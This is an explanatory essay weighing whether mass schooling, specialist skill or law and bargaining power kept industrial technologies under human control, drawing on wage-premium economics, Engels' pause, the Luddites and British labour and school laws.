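# Has education kept new technologies under human control?

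## What the claim says, and what it means to control a technology

Since the late eighteenth century, industrial societies have adopted one powerful technology after another, from the steam engine to the nuclear reactor and the nuclear bomb. These machines made some people rich and put others out of work, and several killed people in ways nobody had planned for. Over roughly the same period, governments built school systems and most of the world's adults learned to read. Many educators and economists think people stayed in charge of their machines mainly because schooling and skills rose along with the machinery, and that a society that wants to stay in charge of artificial intelligence (AI) should raise them again. Critics give the credit to labour laws, trade unions or better engineering. Others doubt that lessons from the history of boilers and looms apply well to a machine that acts on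 its own.

Andreas Schleicher makes the claim in *Educating students for the fourth industrial revolution*, an opinion article in The Hill. He directs education and skills at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that tests fifteen-year-olds around the world. "Education has won the race with technology throughout history," he wrote, but he warned in the same sentence that there is no guarantee it will win in future. The article is undated, but the sentence also appears in *Five myths about education, debunked*, a blog post from May 2018, and Schleicher used it again in Teacher magazine's *Trends shaping education*. The OECD's later *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* collected expert judgements in 2021 on whether computers could solve the OECD's literacy and numeracy tests for adults. The economists Claudia Goldin and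 Lawrence Katz have described the race more precisely, as a model of wages.

The image of a race is about a century old. In the last chapter of *The Outline of History*, his history of the world, the English novelist H. G. Wells (1920) wrote, "Human history becomes more and more a race between education and catastrophe." Teachers' organisations still quote him. Armand Doucet (2026) put the sentence before the table of contents in *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education*, a paper for the teachers' union federation Education International.

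In context, though, Wells's sentence gives little support to the view that education usually wins. In the next sentence he says that catastrophe had already won, both against medieval Christendom's attempt to unite people and against the uniting influence of modern machinery. He was also thinking chiefly of political education, not reading and arithmetic. He wanted people everywhere to learn a common history of the world, so that they would accept a world government before they "perish by their own inventions". In *The New Teaching of History* he complained that school history had narrowed to particular periods just when economic life was becoming worldwide. He partly blamed education itself for the trouble, since it had helped to plant delusions about race and country, so in his view a nation could have full classrooms and still meet catastrophe. He also conceded that nobody could measure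 how much people had to learn, or how soon they could learn it.

Schleicher (2015), in *How can we equip the future workforce for technological change?*, wrote that education failed to keep pace with the Industrial Revolution, that this contributed to widespread suffering, and that public policy took a century to respond with universal schooling. This is hard to reconcile with his own claim that education has won "throughout history", unless winning means eventually catching up, after several generations have lived and died while education lagged behind.

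It is also unclear what education is supposed to have won. The article in The Hill is mostly about how to reform schools and does not explain this. One short passage says that the world now rewards people for using their knowledge and no longer just for having it, which may be a point about jobs and pay. The claim in Teacher magazine is much broader than pay. There, the right skills let people and communities take charge of their future. At the Brookings Institution webinar *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning* in June 2026, Schleicher said that people who do not understand an algorithm will become its slaves. Evidence that schooling raised wages would support a claim about pay but not his remark about algorithms.

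### Four kinds of control

*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* finds that people who say humans should control technology mean several different things, which do not fit together well. Engineers have tended to worry about machines that act in ways their designers did not intend. Social critics ask who benefits from a technology and who has a say in it. The political theorist Langdon Winner worried about dependence on technology. Four senses of control are enough to test the claim about education.

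*Control over the gains* is the ability of most people to share in the income a technology creates. When a mill doubles its output with new looms, the weavers have some of this control if their pay rises along with the owner's profit, but none if the owner keeps all the added income, however well they work the looms.

*Operating control* is the ability of a machine's operators to make it do what they intend without serious accidents. A train driver who can stop at the platform every time has it. One person can lack it over a machine that another manages easily. The essay retells a story by the pseudonymous security writer SwiftOnSecurity about Jessica, a teenager whose hand-me-down laptop has been compromised by strangers and records her through its camera and microphone. Free protective software exists, but she has neither the time nor the interest to learn how to find it and set it up.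 Someone could teach Jessica to protect her laptop, or sell her one that is safe out of the box. A fair part of the dispute about education is about which of these two approaches people took in the past.

*Political control* is a society's ability to decide whether, where and how people use a technology. At the Brookings Institution webinar, Rebecca Winthrop, who directs Brookings' Center for Universal Education, gave the example of Australia, the first country to keep under-16s off social media accounts. Winner's worry about dependence also concerns political control, because a society that can no longer imagine living without a technology has lost part of its freedom to decide about it, even if no law has changed. In the essay's military example, armed forces bought computer networks to push decisions down the ranks, but generals then found that they could command corporals by video link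 and could not resist doing so.

*Authority over the system* is the ability to correct, restrict or stop a system that acts on its own. Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice lacks it. He enchants a broom to do his cleaning, cannot make it stop, and ends up with two brooms when he chops it in half. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used such fables in the mid-twentieth century to make a technical point. As the essay reconstructs it, a program can learn to beat its designer at a game if the legal moves are knowable, a clear criterion scores them as better or worse, and the program can adjust its play towards higher scores. It does not need anything like a human mind. So building a machine does not by itself give anyone authority over it. This problem rarely arises with a steam engine, because whoever can close the valve can stop the engine, and the engine does not adapt to being stopped.

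A society can have one of these kinds of control and lack another. In August 1945, American crews had operating control of the atomic bomb, since they could make it explode where and when they intended, but American voters had no say over a weapon they did not know existed. A town may benefit from the wages at a chemical plant but have no say in where the plant puts its waste.

Smartphones are a more familiar case. At the Brookings Institution webinar, Schleicher said that in many countries 40 to 50 per cent of fifteen-year-olds report that their own or other people's phones leave them unable to concentrate in mathematics lessons. These are round figures from spoken remarks. He also said that the large differences between countries in leisure use of technology come mostly from regulation. A government that bans phones from classrooms gains political control quickly, perhaps within a year.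 But the ban gives it no authority over the software that selects what a child sees once the phone is back on, and does not make teenagers better at managing their own attention.

### Three kinds of education

"Education" is nearly as ambiguous, and can mean three things. *Mass schooling* is general education for most of the population. Historians measure it by literacy, enrolment or years of school, and a law that keeps every child in class until fourteen raises it. *Specialist skill* is the trained competence of a minority, such as an inspector who can tell from the state of a boiler plate that the boiler will not last the winter. *Public understanding* is what ordinary citizens know about a technology and its risks, such as roughly what radiation does to the body.

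Mass schooling and the training of specialists overlap. Wells thought that England must have produced scores of Newtons who never learnt to read, and he expected universal schooling to find such people. On that argument, a country gets its specialists through mass schooling. A defender of the claim can add that every competent boiler inspector went to primary school first. That is true, but it supports the claim about mass schooling only if it also mattered that everyone else went. If a few thousand inspectors and engineers kept the boilers from bursting, a country could in principle have schooled a small minority and been just as safe.

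Mass schooling may also affect political control. Schleicher's 2015 article *Education in an Uncertain World*, reprinted by the United Nations Development Programme, reports that in every country with comparable data, adults with weaker literacy are more likely to see themselves as objects of the political process rather than actors in it. This is a correlation, and poverty could cause both the weak literacy and the sense of powerlessness. It is still the right kind of evidence, because researchers can measure literacy separately from the control it is meant to explain.

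Some wider definitions lose this advantage. At the Brookings Institution webinar, Schleicher was asked about AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI systems and judge their output and risks. He said his organisation's framework is not really about technology, and put at its centre the ability to think for oneself, live with people who are different, make ethical decisions and navigate ambiguity. Those may well be the right things to teach, but if education means good judgement in general, then any society that handled a technology well was educated by definition, and no case could count against the claim.

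### What "mainly" adds, and how to test it

Hardly anyone denies that education helped. That means only that people would have had somewhat less control without it, and even one competent engine driver is strong evidence for that. Saying that education was "mainly" responsible implies that schooling and skills did more than the other causes, so that a society with good schools and weak laws would have fared better than one with poor schools and strong laws. A government that believes this can put most of its money and attention into schools and training and leave the rules for later. If education was only one of several things that helped, that would be a mistake, possibly a bad one.

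Even Schleicher's advice goes beyond skills. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Education Systems in the AI Revolution*, slides for a conference in Jerusalem, Schleicher (2026) says that human skills matter more as machines get smarter, but also that every AI decision must be open to human challenge. Someone has to impose that requirement on the software's suppliers, which a pupil cannot do, however well taught.

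The first of four main rival answers is that workers and voters used elections, laws and the bargaining power of unions to force the owners of machines to share the gains and pay for safety. The second is that a trained minority kept the machines under control, and the schooling of the majority had little to do with it. The third is that engineers changed the machines until an ordinary person could use them without much harm. The fourth is that AI breaks the pattern, whatever happened before, because earlier machines neither acted on their own nor caught up with the skills that schools teach.

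Four tests help to choose between the claim and its rivals.

1. Did people ever gain control without the education in question? One such case shows that the education was not necessary. It takes a run of them to damage "mainly", since a main cause can be absent now and then.
2. Did educated societies ever lose control? If they did, education was not enough, and one then wants to know what else was missing.
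3. Which came first? Schooling that arrived after the control cannot have produced it. Schooling that arrived before might have, though a growing economy can pay for schools and safer machines alike.
4. Does another cause explain the result better? A rival does so if control changed when the rival changed, in places where schooling stayed much the same.

The fourth test can be awkward to apply because the causes depend on one another. Boiler inspections, for example, require both people who know how to inspect a boiler and a law that gives them the right to enter the boiler house. When control needs both, there may be no fact about which contributed more, but one can still ask which was missing just before things improved.

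Without the other tests, the order of events in the century of delay that Schleicher described can't show whether education brought technology under control. Machines came first, then hardship, then universal schooling. A defender can take that as support, because most people had little share in the gains while they had little schooling, and a larger share once they had more. But during the same century British workers also formed unions and won the vote, and Parliament passed a series of factory acts, so the dates fit the rival answer about law equally well. Separating the two explanations would require evidence from places where the schools came long before the laws, or long after.

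## The view that schooling kept people ahead of their machines

Economists have done more than anyone else to make the claim about education testable, and they have tested it by studying pay. Their question is narrower than Schleicher's. They ask whether most workers share the extra income when a new technology arrives, or only the few who already have the right skills.

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave the idea of the race its modern form in a 1974 article and in his book *Income Distribution* (1975). He thought pay depends on the mismatch between the qualifications employers want and those people have. Where employers want many engineers and few people have the training, engineers earn a lot. If the two matched, incomes could become almost equal. New technology keeps raising the demand for educated people and schools keep raising the supply, so the pay gap depends on which grows faster.

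Goldin and Katz applied this idea to American history in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). The United States opened its schools to most people earlier than other countries did. This left Americans "in the best position to invent, be entrepreneurial" and produce things with advanced technology, they say in a passage quoted by the education news site Chalkbeat in *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026). Wider schooling also meant that the education needed to profit from new machines was no longer limited to a small elite.

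*Can the Recovery Mechanism Survive AI?* (2026), an essay on skills and labour, calls this process a recovery mechanism. Schools produced engineers after factories replaced artisans, and universities produced programmers after computers replaced clerks. The essay also points out an assumption that economists rarely state, that education keeps working however much a technology disrupts everything else. That assumption was safe for the steam engine because it could not do students' schoolwork for them.

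### How the race works

Suppose employers hire two kinds of worker, educated (S) and other (U). The two can replace each other in some tasks but not in all, and employers pay each kind according to what one more such worker adds to output. Then

ln(skill premium) = (1/σ)[D − ln(S/U)]

The skill premium in the formula is the ratio of educated workers' wages to other workers' wages, so it is 1.5 when educated workers earn 50 per cent more. "Ln" is the natural logarithm. Economists call a change of 0.01 in a logarithm a log point, and for small changes it is roughly one per cent.

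S/U is the ratio of educated workers to other workers. It rises when the young people entering work have more schooling than the old people leaving it. D is an index of how strongly production methods favour educated workers. A machine that replaces ten labourers and needs two technicians raises D. Economists call this skill-biased technological change.

The last term, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other. If σ is 1.6 and the relative wage of educated workers rises by 1 per cent, employers cut their ratio of educated to other workers by about 1.6 per cent. When σ is high, a shortage or glut of graduates doesn't change the premium much, because employers hire whichever kind of worker is cheaper.

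In a made-up but realistic example, D grows by 3.5 log points a year and S/U by 2.5, and σ is 1.6. Demand gains 1 log point on supply each year, so the premium rises by 1/1.6, or about 0.6 log points a year. Over twenty years the rise comes to 12.5 log points, enough to take educated workers from earning 50 per cent more than the others to earning about 70 per cent more. If schooling had raised S/U by 3.5 log points a year as well, the premium would have stayed at 50 per cent. If it had raised S/U by 4.5, the premium would have fallen to about 32 per cent.

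In this model the premium stays down only while schooling keeps growing. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, used American data to estimate σ at about 1.62, so a 10 per cent increase in the relative supply of graduates lowers the college premium by around 6 per cent. They also estimated that demand for graduates grew by almost 2.7 log points a year between 1914 and 2017. At that pace, demand growth cancels the effect of the extra 10 per cent in less than four years. Even a country with the best schools in the world could see its pay gap widen if attendance were no higher than a generation earlier.

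### The American record

The gap did widen for most of the nineteenth century. No representative survey recorded both schooling and earnings before the Iowa state census of 1915, so for earlier years Autor and colleagues compared the pay of clerks, whose work typically required a high school education, with that of production workers. Their figures from the 1820s to the 1880s cover civilians whom army forts hired as clerks, artisans and labourers. Clerks' pay advantage grew over the century because large firms wanted more clerks and few children could get to a high school. American industry grew for about ninety years while the rewards of education went to a small group, which fits Schleicher's remark that education was late for the Industrial Revolution.

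From about 1910, communities across the United States opened secondary schooling to most teenagers, in what historians call the high school movement. High school graduates had been an elite at the start of the century, but by 1940 the median young American had graduated from high school. The wage premium for high school graduates fell substantially between 1914 and 1960, and the premium for college graduates narrowed between 1914 and 1950. This is the best American evidence for the claim, because the schools expanded before the pay gaps narrowed.

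The expansion was also very large. Americans born in 1876 had on average 7.3 years of schooling by the age of thirty, and those born in 1951 had 13.2. Each generation got about two years more than its parents. Then the growth almost stopped. People born in 1966 had barely more schooling than those born in 1951, and those born in 1987 reached only 14.3 years. Someone born in 1951 turned thirty in 1981, so the slowdown began to affect the workforce at around the time the college premium started to rise sharply. College graduates earned about 49 per cent more than high school graduates in 1979, and about 96 per cent more in 2017.

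The table shows the race in each period, in log points a year, rounded from estimates by Autor and colleagues. "Graduates" includes half of the people who started college but didn't finish, and the other half count as high school workers. The change in the premium equals the growth in demand minus the growth in supply, all divided by σ.

| Period | Growth in relative supply of graduates | Growth in relative demand for graduates | Lead of demand over supply | Change in college premium |
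|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 to 1939 | 2.6 | 1.7 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 1939 to 1959 | 2.6 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 1959 to 1979 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1979 to 1999 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1999 to 2017 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Whole period | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The figures do not fit the claim that "education has won the race with technology throughout history." From 1914 to 1959, the supply of educated workers grew faster than demand for them by almost a log point a year. The two grew at about the same rate for the next twenty years. From 1979 to 1999 demand grew faster by nearly two log points a year, and it has grown slightly faster since. Over the whole century supply and demand grew by almost the same amount, and the wage premium for educated workers was slightly higher in 2017 than in 1914, when it was already high.

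Defenders of the claim can still cite the years when schooling fell behind. If schooling held the gap down, the gap should have widened when schooling slowed, and it did. Autor and colleagues compared 1979–2017 with 1939–1979 and found that slower growth in the supply of graduates accounts for 62 per cent of the change in the premium's path, and faster growth in demand for the other 38 per cent. Katz (2025) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023 in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, prepared for the Jackson Hole symposium of central bankers. On Katz's slides, supply accounts for about three-quarters of the change and demand for about one-quarter.

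If the relative supply of graduates had kept growing after 1979 at its earlier pace of 3.07 log points a year, and demand had grown as it did, the college wage premium would have risen by about 5 log points by 2017 instead of 27. But that pace would have been hard to sustain. If educational attainment had kept rising at the old rate, the average American born in 1987 would have had about sixteen years of schooling, enough for a four-year degree. The calculation also assumes that the extra graduates would not have affected demand. Firms may buy more machines that need graduates when graduates are plentiful, which would have raised demand and offset some of the benefit.

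Supply and a few trend lines fit the college premium very closely, accounting for about 95 per cent of its variation, but the early data are thin. Only four of the 59 observations Autor and colleagues used come from before 1963 (1914, 1939, 1949 and 1959), and they had to rely on data from Iowa for the growth in the supply of graduates between 1914 and 1939. The evidence on the college premium is therefore weakest for the years when education did best.

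A bigger weakness is that none of the researchers measured technology. Autor and colleagues assumed that demand followed a smooth trend, with changes of slope in 1959 and 1992, and interpreted that trend as skill-biased technological change. The trend also captures anything else that moved pay steadily in one direction, and they accept that weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage may account for part of the faster growth in estimated demand after 1979. They still have a good reason for giving technology the main role. Within individual industries and firms, employers kept replacing less educated workers with graduates even as graduates became more expensive, which a change in bargaining power alone would not lead them to do.

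Some episodes still do not fit. The college premium in 1949 was about 14 log points lower than supply and trend would predict, which Autor and colleagues attribute to strong unions, tight labour markets and government pressure on wages. They also find it puzzling that the growth of demand slowed in the early 1990s, when computers were spreading through offices.

### Why schooling would help with new machines

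The formula doesn't explain why a new machine should favour educated people. Many early factory machines did the opposite, replacing skilled artisans with people who had little training. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed the standard answer in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), which is that education matters most in jobs that require people to adapt to change. For example, a farmer who can read the results of a seed trial will probably try a good new seed years before a neighbour who waits to see how it grows in other people's fields.

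Nelson and Phelps put this into two simple models. Both separate the best technology available, T, from the technology people actually use, A. In one model, education shortens the delay between the invention of a technique and its use. In the other, the speed of catching up depends on how far behind people are and on how much education, h, they have:

growth rate of A = Φ(h) × (T − A)/A

Φ(h) is a number that rises with education. If the best technology improves at a steady rate λ, the technology in use eventually improves at the same rate, and the gap between the two settles at λ/Φ(h). For example, if the best technology improves by 2 per cent a year, it will end up 20 per cent ahead of what a well-schooled workforce (Φ = 0.10) uses and 50 per cent ahead of what a poorly schooled one (Φ = 0.04) uses. If the rate rises to 4 per cent, the gaps become 40 and 100 per cent. Education never closes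 the gap in this model, but it is worth more when technology improves faster. If technology stood still, everyone would eventually catch up and this advantage of schooling would vanish.

Theodore Schultz, an American economist who had studied farming in poor countries, made a broader version of the argument in *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria* (1974, published in a journal in 1975). He used "disequilibrium" to mean a situation in which people's habits no longer suit their circumstances. A family that has farmed the same land in the same way for generations knows by experience how much to sow and when, and schooling can add little. But when fertiliser becomes cheap or a better seed arrives, someone has to notice that the old routine is now wasteful and work out what to do instead. Schultz thought that schooling makes people better at this, whether the change comes from a machine,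 a price or a move to the city.

If he was right, the claim is much stronger, because schools would not have to predict which machines are coming. A nineteenth-century village school that taught nothing about electricity could still have prepared its pupils to live and work with it.

Educated people might also master new machines first because quick learners tend to do well at school and stay there longer, even if school taught them nothing about adapting. It is hard to tell from figures on pay or early adoption whether schooling or a prior ability to learn quickly is responsible. The difference matters for policy because keeping slow learners in school for three more years would bring the benefit Schultz described only if the classes themselves made them better at adapting.

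Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) turned this idea into a measurable account of the American college premium in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*. In their model, educated workers are better at learning new technologies. As a technology ages, it becomes standardised and other workers can use it too. The premium therefore depends on the mix of new and old technologies in use, which depends on how fast inventors have been producing new ones.

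*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how Hassan and colleagues traced 6,259 technologies through the text of US patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. When a technology first emerges, 57 per cent of the jobs associated with it require a college degree, and eighty years later only 34 per cent do. The advertisements date from 2011 to 2023, so the researchers compared technologies of very different ages instead of following each one for eighty years.

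A shift towards newer technologies can raise the premium without any technology becoming harder to use. If half of all jobs involve brand-new technologies and half involve eighty-year-old ones, about 46 per cent of jobs need a degree. If a burst of invention raises the proportion of jobs involving new technologies to three-quarters, 51 per cent of jobs need a degree, and this figure falls again once the burst ends and its products become routine. The United States seems to have had such a burst. By the researchers' count, 25 to 30 new technologies a year appeared before 1970, nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s, and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s.

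With these numbers, the model produces a 32 per cent increase in the college premium between 1980 and 2010 and reproduces the levelling off that followed. It also fits differences between places and age groups that a single national trend can't explain. New technologies reach big cities first. The most common technology in the densest one per cent of US cities is 34 years old, against 48 years in the less dense half. The college premium rose more in cities than in the countryside between 1980 and 2005, and the model accounts for 6.2 of the 8.7 log points of that difference. It also accounts for about half of the extra rise among young workers, on the assumption that they learn new technologies faster than older workers do.

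David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, whose paper the NBER digest also describes, found a similar pattern by looking at job titles that appeared for the first time in the Census Bureau's list of occupations. Jobs with titles added between 2000 and 2018 paid 4.7 log points more than comparable older work, but those with titles from the 1970s paid slightly less. About 18 per cent of workers held a new kind of job, and people with advanced degrees were only 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold one than high school graduates. Educated people do seem to get to new work first, but most of the people who do it are not especially well educated.

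All this supports the idea that education helps people deal with new technology, but it supports less strongly the claim that education is *mainly* what keeps them in charge. In the account by Hassan and colleagues, less educated people catch up partly because the technology becomes standard and no longer takes a degree to use. A word processor needed a trained operator in 1980 but hardly needs a manual today. If that is typical, engineers and designers deserve some of the credit that schools get in the race model. The two accounts also differ on why the premium rose after 1980. Autor, Goldin and Katz mostly blame the slowdown in schooling. On the other account, a temporary surge of new technologies could have raised the premium even without that slowdown, and the premium would eventually have fallen again.

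### What has changed since 2000

The race explains much less of the growth in wage inequality over the last quarter-century. Autor and colleagues took American workers' wages in 1980, revalued each person's years of schooling at the rates employers paid in a later year, and checked how much of the later inequality this produced. They then did the same in reverse, starting from the later year, and averaged the two results. Rising returns to education accounted for 75 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 38 per cent between 2000 and 2017. When Katz extended the second period to 2023, the share fell to 33 per cent. For the whole period since 1980, it is 54 per cent.

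Most of the rest comes from growing inequality among college graduates, including the rise of the top one per cent of earners. Among workers without college education, inequality has hardly changed since 2000. The race model can't explain much of this because it treats all graduates as one group with one wage. Sending more people to college might narrow the pay gap between a nurse and a shop assistant, but not obviously the one between a nurse and a fund manager, who both have degrees.

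The rise in the return to education was also confined to college and postgraduate study. Between 1980 and 2017 the return to a year of college rose from about 7.6 to 14.1 log points, and the return to a year of graduate or professional school from 6.7 to 17.6. The return to a year of schooling up to the end of high school stayed at about 6. In 2000, only 31 per cent of the American labour force had a bachelor's degree. So much of the evidence since 1980 is about a level of education that most workers did not have, unlike the evidence for the high school era, which is about mass schooling.

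Graduates' wage advantage has stopped growing. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* reports that graduates had become 45 per cent of the labour force by January 2025, while demand for them seems to have weakened. In 2010 employers posted 1.2 online job advertisements that required a degree for every one that did not, and by 2020 they posted only 0.6. Demand may have weakened because a burst of invention ended, as Hassan and colleagues would expect, or because employers stopped asking for degrees that the work never needed. The premium is still high by historical standards, as Chalkbeat notes, so the end of its growth is hardly evidence that education has caught up with technology.

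In the simple version of the race, a technology that makes graduates more productive should also help other workers, though by less. Yet the pay of American workers without degrees has fallen over long stretches. Autor counts this against the race as a complete explanation in a review of four decades of research, summarised in Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*. He notes that these workers lost ground as the minimum wage declined and unions weakened.

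Katz concludes that the model works well for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, with unions and minimum wages also playing key parts, and that it is still relevant but "needs tweaks" for the twenty-first. The main change he favours is to look at tasks instead of whole workers. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine may take over some while making a person better at the rest. The same machine can therefore raise the value of one worker's expertise and destroy the value of another's.

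On this view, new technologies changed the kind of education employers needed, not just the amount. Factories eroded the value of artisans' skills and created work for large numbers of high school graduates, in offices as well as on the factory floor. Computers then eroded the routine clerical and production work those graduates had been doing and raised the value of expert judgement, which employers mostly sought from people with degrees. Schools adjusted to a different demand each time, and a country that had responded to computers by building more high schools like those of 1920 would have got little for its money. Katz leaves open which kinds of expertise AI will erode and which it will make more valuable.

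### Pay is only part of the matter

Even at its best, the race model is evidence about control over the gains, and only about part of that. The skill premium compares some workers' pay with others' and leaves out how much of the new income goes to workers at all. In the mill whose owner keeps all the added income, the premium does not change as long as clerks and weavers both earn what they earned before. By the race model's measure, education has kept up with technology, even though nobody who works there has gained anything. Workers in the United States did much better than that in the middle of the twentieth century, when prosperity was what Autor and colleagues call broadly shared, but showing this requires figures on profits and wage levels.

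The work of Nelson and Phelps and of Schultz comes closer to addressing operating control, because people who learn quickly how a machine works presumably also run it better. But economists in this tradition study how soon people adopt a technology and what they earn from it, not how often accidents happen. A factory that installs a new boiler early and pays its engineers well can still have a boiler explosion.

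The evidence has no bearing on political control, or on authority over a system that acts on its own. Either can be weak while schooling and wages do well. In 1945, American voters had no say over the atomic bomb, even though the median young American had finished high school and the pay gap between graduates and everyone else was narrowing faster than the race model can explain.

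## The view that law and bargaining power did the work

The race model compares the pay of clerks and weavers but leaves out the mill owner. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), include the owner in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that most people have gained from new machines only when the technology created new tasks for workers as well as taking over old ones, and only when workers had enough power, through unions and votes, to claim part of the extra income. If they are right, a well-educated workforce without that power can double its output and see little change in its pay.

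Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, test the argument about law and bargaining power on the English cotton trade. The argument is mostly about who controls the gains from new technology. Acemoglu and Johnson do not dismiss schooling, and Knowable Magazine lists reskilling programmes and government intervention among their remedies for AI.

### How a better machine can lower pay

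Many economists have assumed that wages follow output per worker. Acemoglu and Johnson call this assumption the productivity bandwagon. It can fail because

average wage = labour's share of output × output per worker

Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of what a country produces, and automation cuts their share to 54 per cent. If output per worker rises by 5 per cent, the average wage falls by 5.5 per cent. Output per worker has to rise by more than 11 per cent for the average wage to rise. The workers' share can fall because employers pay for what one more worker would add, and in a factory where machines do nearly everything, one more worker may add very little.

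In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed this into a theory of tasks. In their theory, automation pushes workers out of some tasks, which lowers labour's share. It also makes goods cheaper, so people buy more and firms hire for the tasks that remain. New tasks, such as repairing the machines, raise labour's share again. The worst case for workers is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so" technology, a machine only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, because those people lose their jobs and the economy hardly gets richer.

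Schooling cannot prevent this by making people better at a task that a machine does for less, but it can help them move to other tasks if enough exist.

### From the spinning machine to the power loom

In the early eighteenth century it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton. By about 1795 it took 300. Spinning machines put many home spinners out of work, but they also made weavers' labour scarce, because there was so much cheap yarn to weave. Weavers prospered for about twenty years, and by one account they earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Few of them can have had a vote, since fewer than one British man in ten did, and in 1799 Parliament banned unions. This suggests that new work can raise pay even when workers are politically weak.

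Some workers tried to control the machines directly. In 1811 stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire began smashing the knitting frames of employers who cut rates or hired untrained workers. They acted in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In Yorkshire the Luddites were cloth finishers who attacked shearing frames, and in Lancashire crowds attacked mills that used power looms. The stocking-makers had used frames for generations and did not object to the frame itself. They wanted a say in how employers used it, which is a claim to political control.

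Parliament had repealed old laws that restricted machinery in the woollen trade. In 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the troubled counties. In January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York for crimes that included the murder of a mill owner and an attack on a mill. Many Luddites were highly skilled craftsmen, but their specialist skill did not give them political control.

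Handloom weavers suffered next, as power looms spread and thousands of people kept entering the trade. Their average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, a drop of more than half after allowing for prices. Retraining for the new machines would not have helped many of them, because in 1820 there were about 240,000 handloom weavers and only 11,000 factory weaving jobs. Even if retrained weavers had filled all those jobs, more than nine in ten handloom weavers would have remained at the handloom. Factory owners also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Factory workers' weekly pay rose only from 121 pence in 1806 to 124 in 1820, and it bought about 10 per cent less than before.

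David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work saying he had changed his mind. The weavers' petitions to Parliament had failed, and many weavers began to demand reform of Parliament itself. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for reform, and troops broke up the meeting in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

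### Engels' pause

Historians disagree about how typical the weavers' misfortune was. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier lag in wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of the English working class in the 1840s. On Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, and the rate of profit doubled.

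In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) thinks the gap was much smaller. He says that Allen's own method should have given 39 per cent growth in output per worker, and that Allen's price index gives an 18 per cent rise in wages. Gregory Clark puts wage growth over the same sixty years at 46.5 per cent, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put it at 35 per cent, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data.

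He also objects that Allen calculated labour's share by dividing workers' pay by the price of what they bought, such as bread and rent. That measures how well workers lived, but to find their share of output, one should divide their pay by the price of what the country produced. The two prices diverged because British factories made cotton cloth more and more cheaply and sold much of it abroad. Using the price of output, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, while Allen has it falling from 56 to 44. Profits took a growing share in Crafts's figures too, but at the expense of landlords.

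If Crafts is right, wages rose slowly because output per worker rose slowly, and workers as a class kept their share of income when hardly any of them could vote. The bargaining account would then lose much of its best evidence. Even so, Crafts calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating", and his main example is the handloom weavers.

Allen's account of why the pause ended gives little support to either side. New machines and the growing towns around them needed a lot of capital, and in most industries capital could not easily replace labour. Capital was therefore scarce, and profits rose. Owners invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. Allen's model reproduces the pause and roughly when it ended, although it contains no unions, votes or schools. He left schooling out because literacy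 and school attendance rose little during the industrial revolution. When he removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared. But he had fitted the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, so it was bound to match those years, and a good fit does not prove that unions and laws made no difference.

### Which came first in Britain

The table lists the main British laws on work, unions and voting alongside those on schooling. The school laws of 1870, 1880 and 1891 applied to England and Wales.

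| Year | Work, unions and votes | Schooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1799–1800 | Parliament bans unions | |
| 1824–25 | Unions become legal, with tight limits on strikes | |
| 1832 | Much of the middle class gains the vote | |
| 1833 | Factory Act bars children under nine from most textile mills, limits older children's hours and creates inspectors | The same act requires two hours' schooling a day for younger mill children |
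| 1847 | Ten-hour limit for women and teenagers in textile mills | |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns gain the vote | |
| 1870 | | Local boards may build schools and compel attendance |
| 1871–75 | Unions gain firmer legal status and the right to picket peacefully | |
| 1880 | | Attendance becomes compulsory up to the age of ten |
| 1884 | Many working men in the countryside gain the vote | |
| 1891 | | Most elementary schooling becomes free |

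Compulsory schooling came too late to have ended the pause. A child who was five in 1880 turned 21 in 1896, by which time wages had been rising with output for about half a century. But the working-class vote and secure unions also came after wages had begun to rise. Of the political changes, only the early Factory Acts and a weak right to form unions were in place by the 1840s, and the acts limited hours and child labour but did not set pay. This may be why Acemoglu and Johnson give new tasks such a large role. Railways and heavy industry created jobs for drivers, repairers and clerks, and these jobs became widespread after about 1850. In their account, unions and votes then helped workers claim more of the proceeds.

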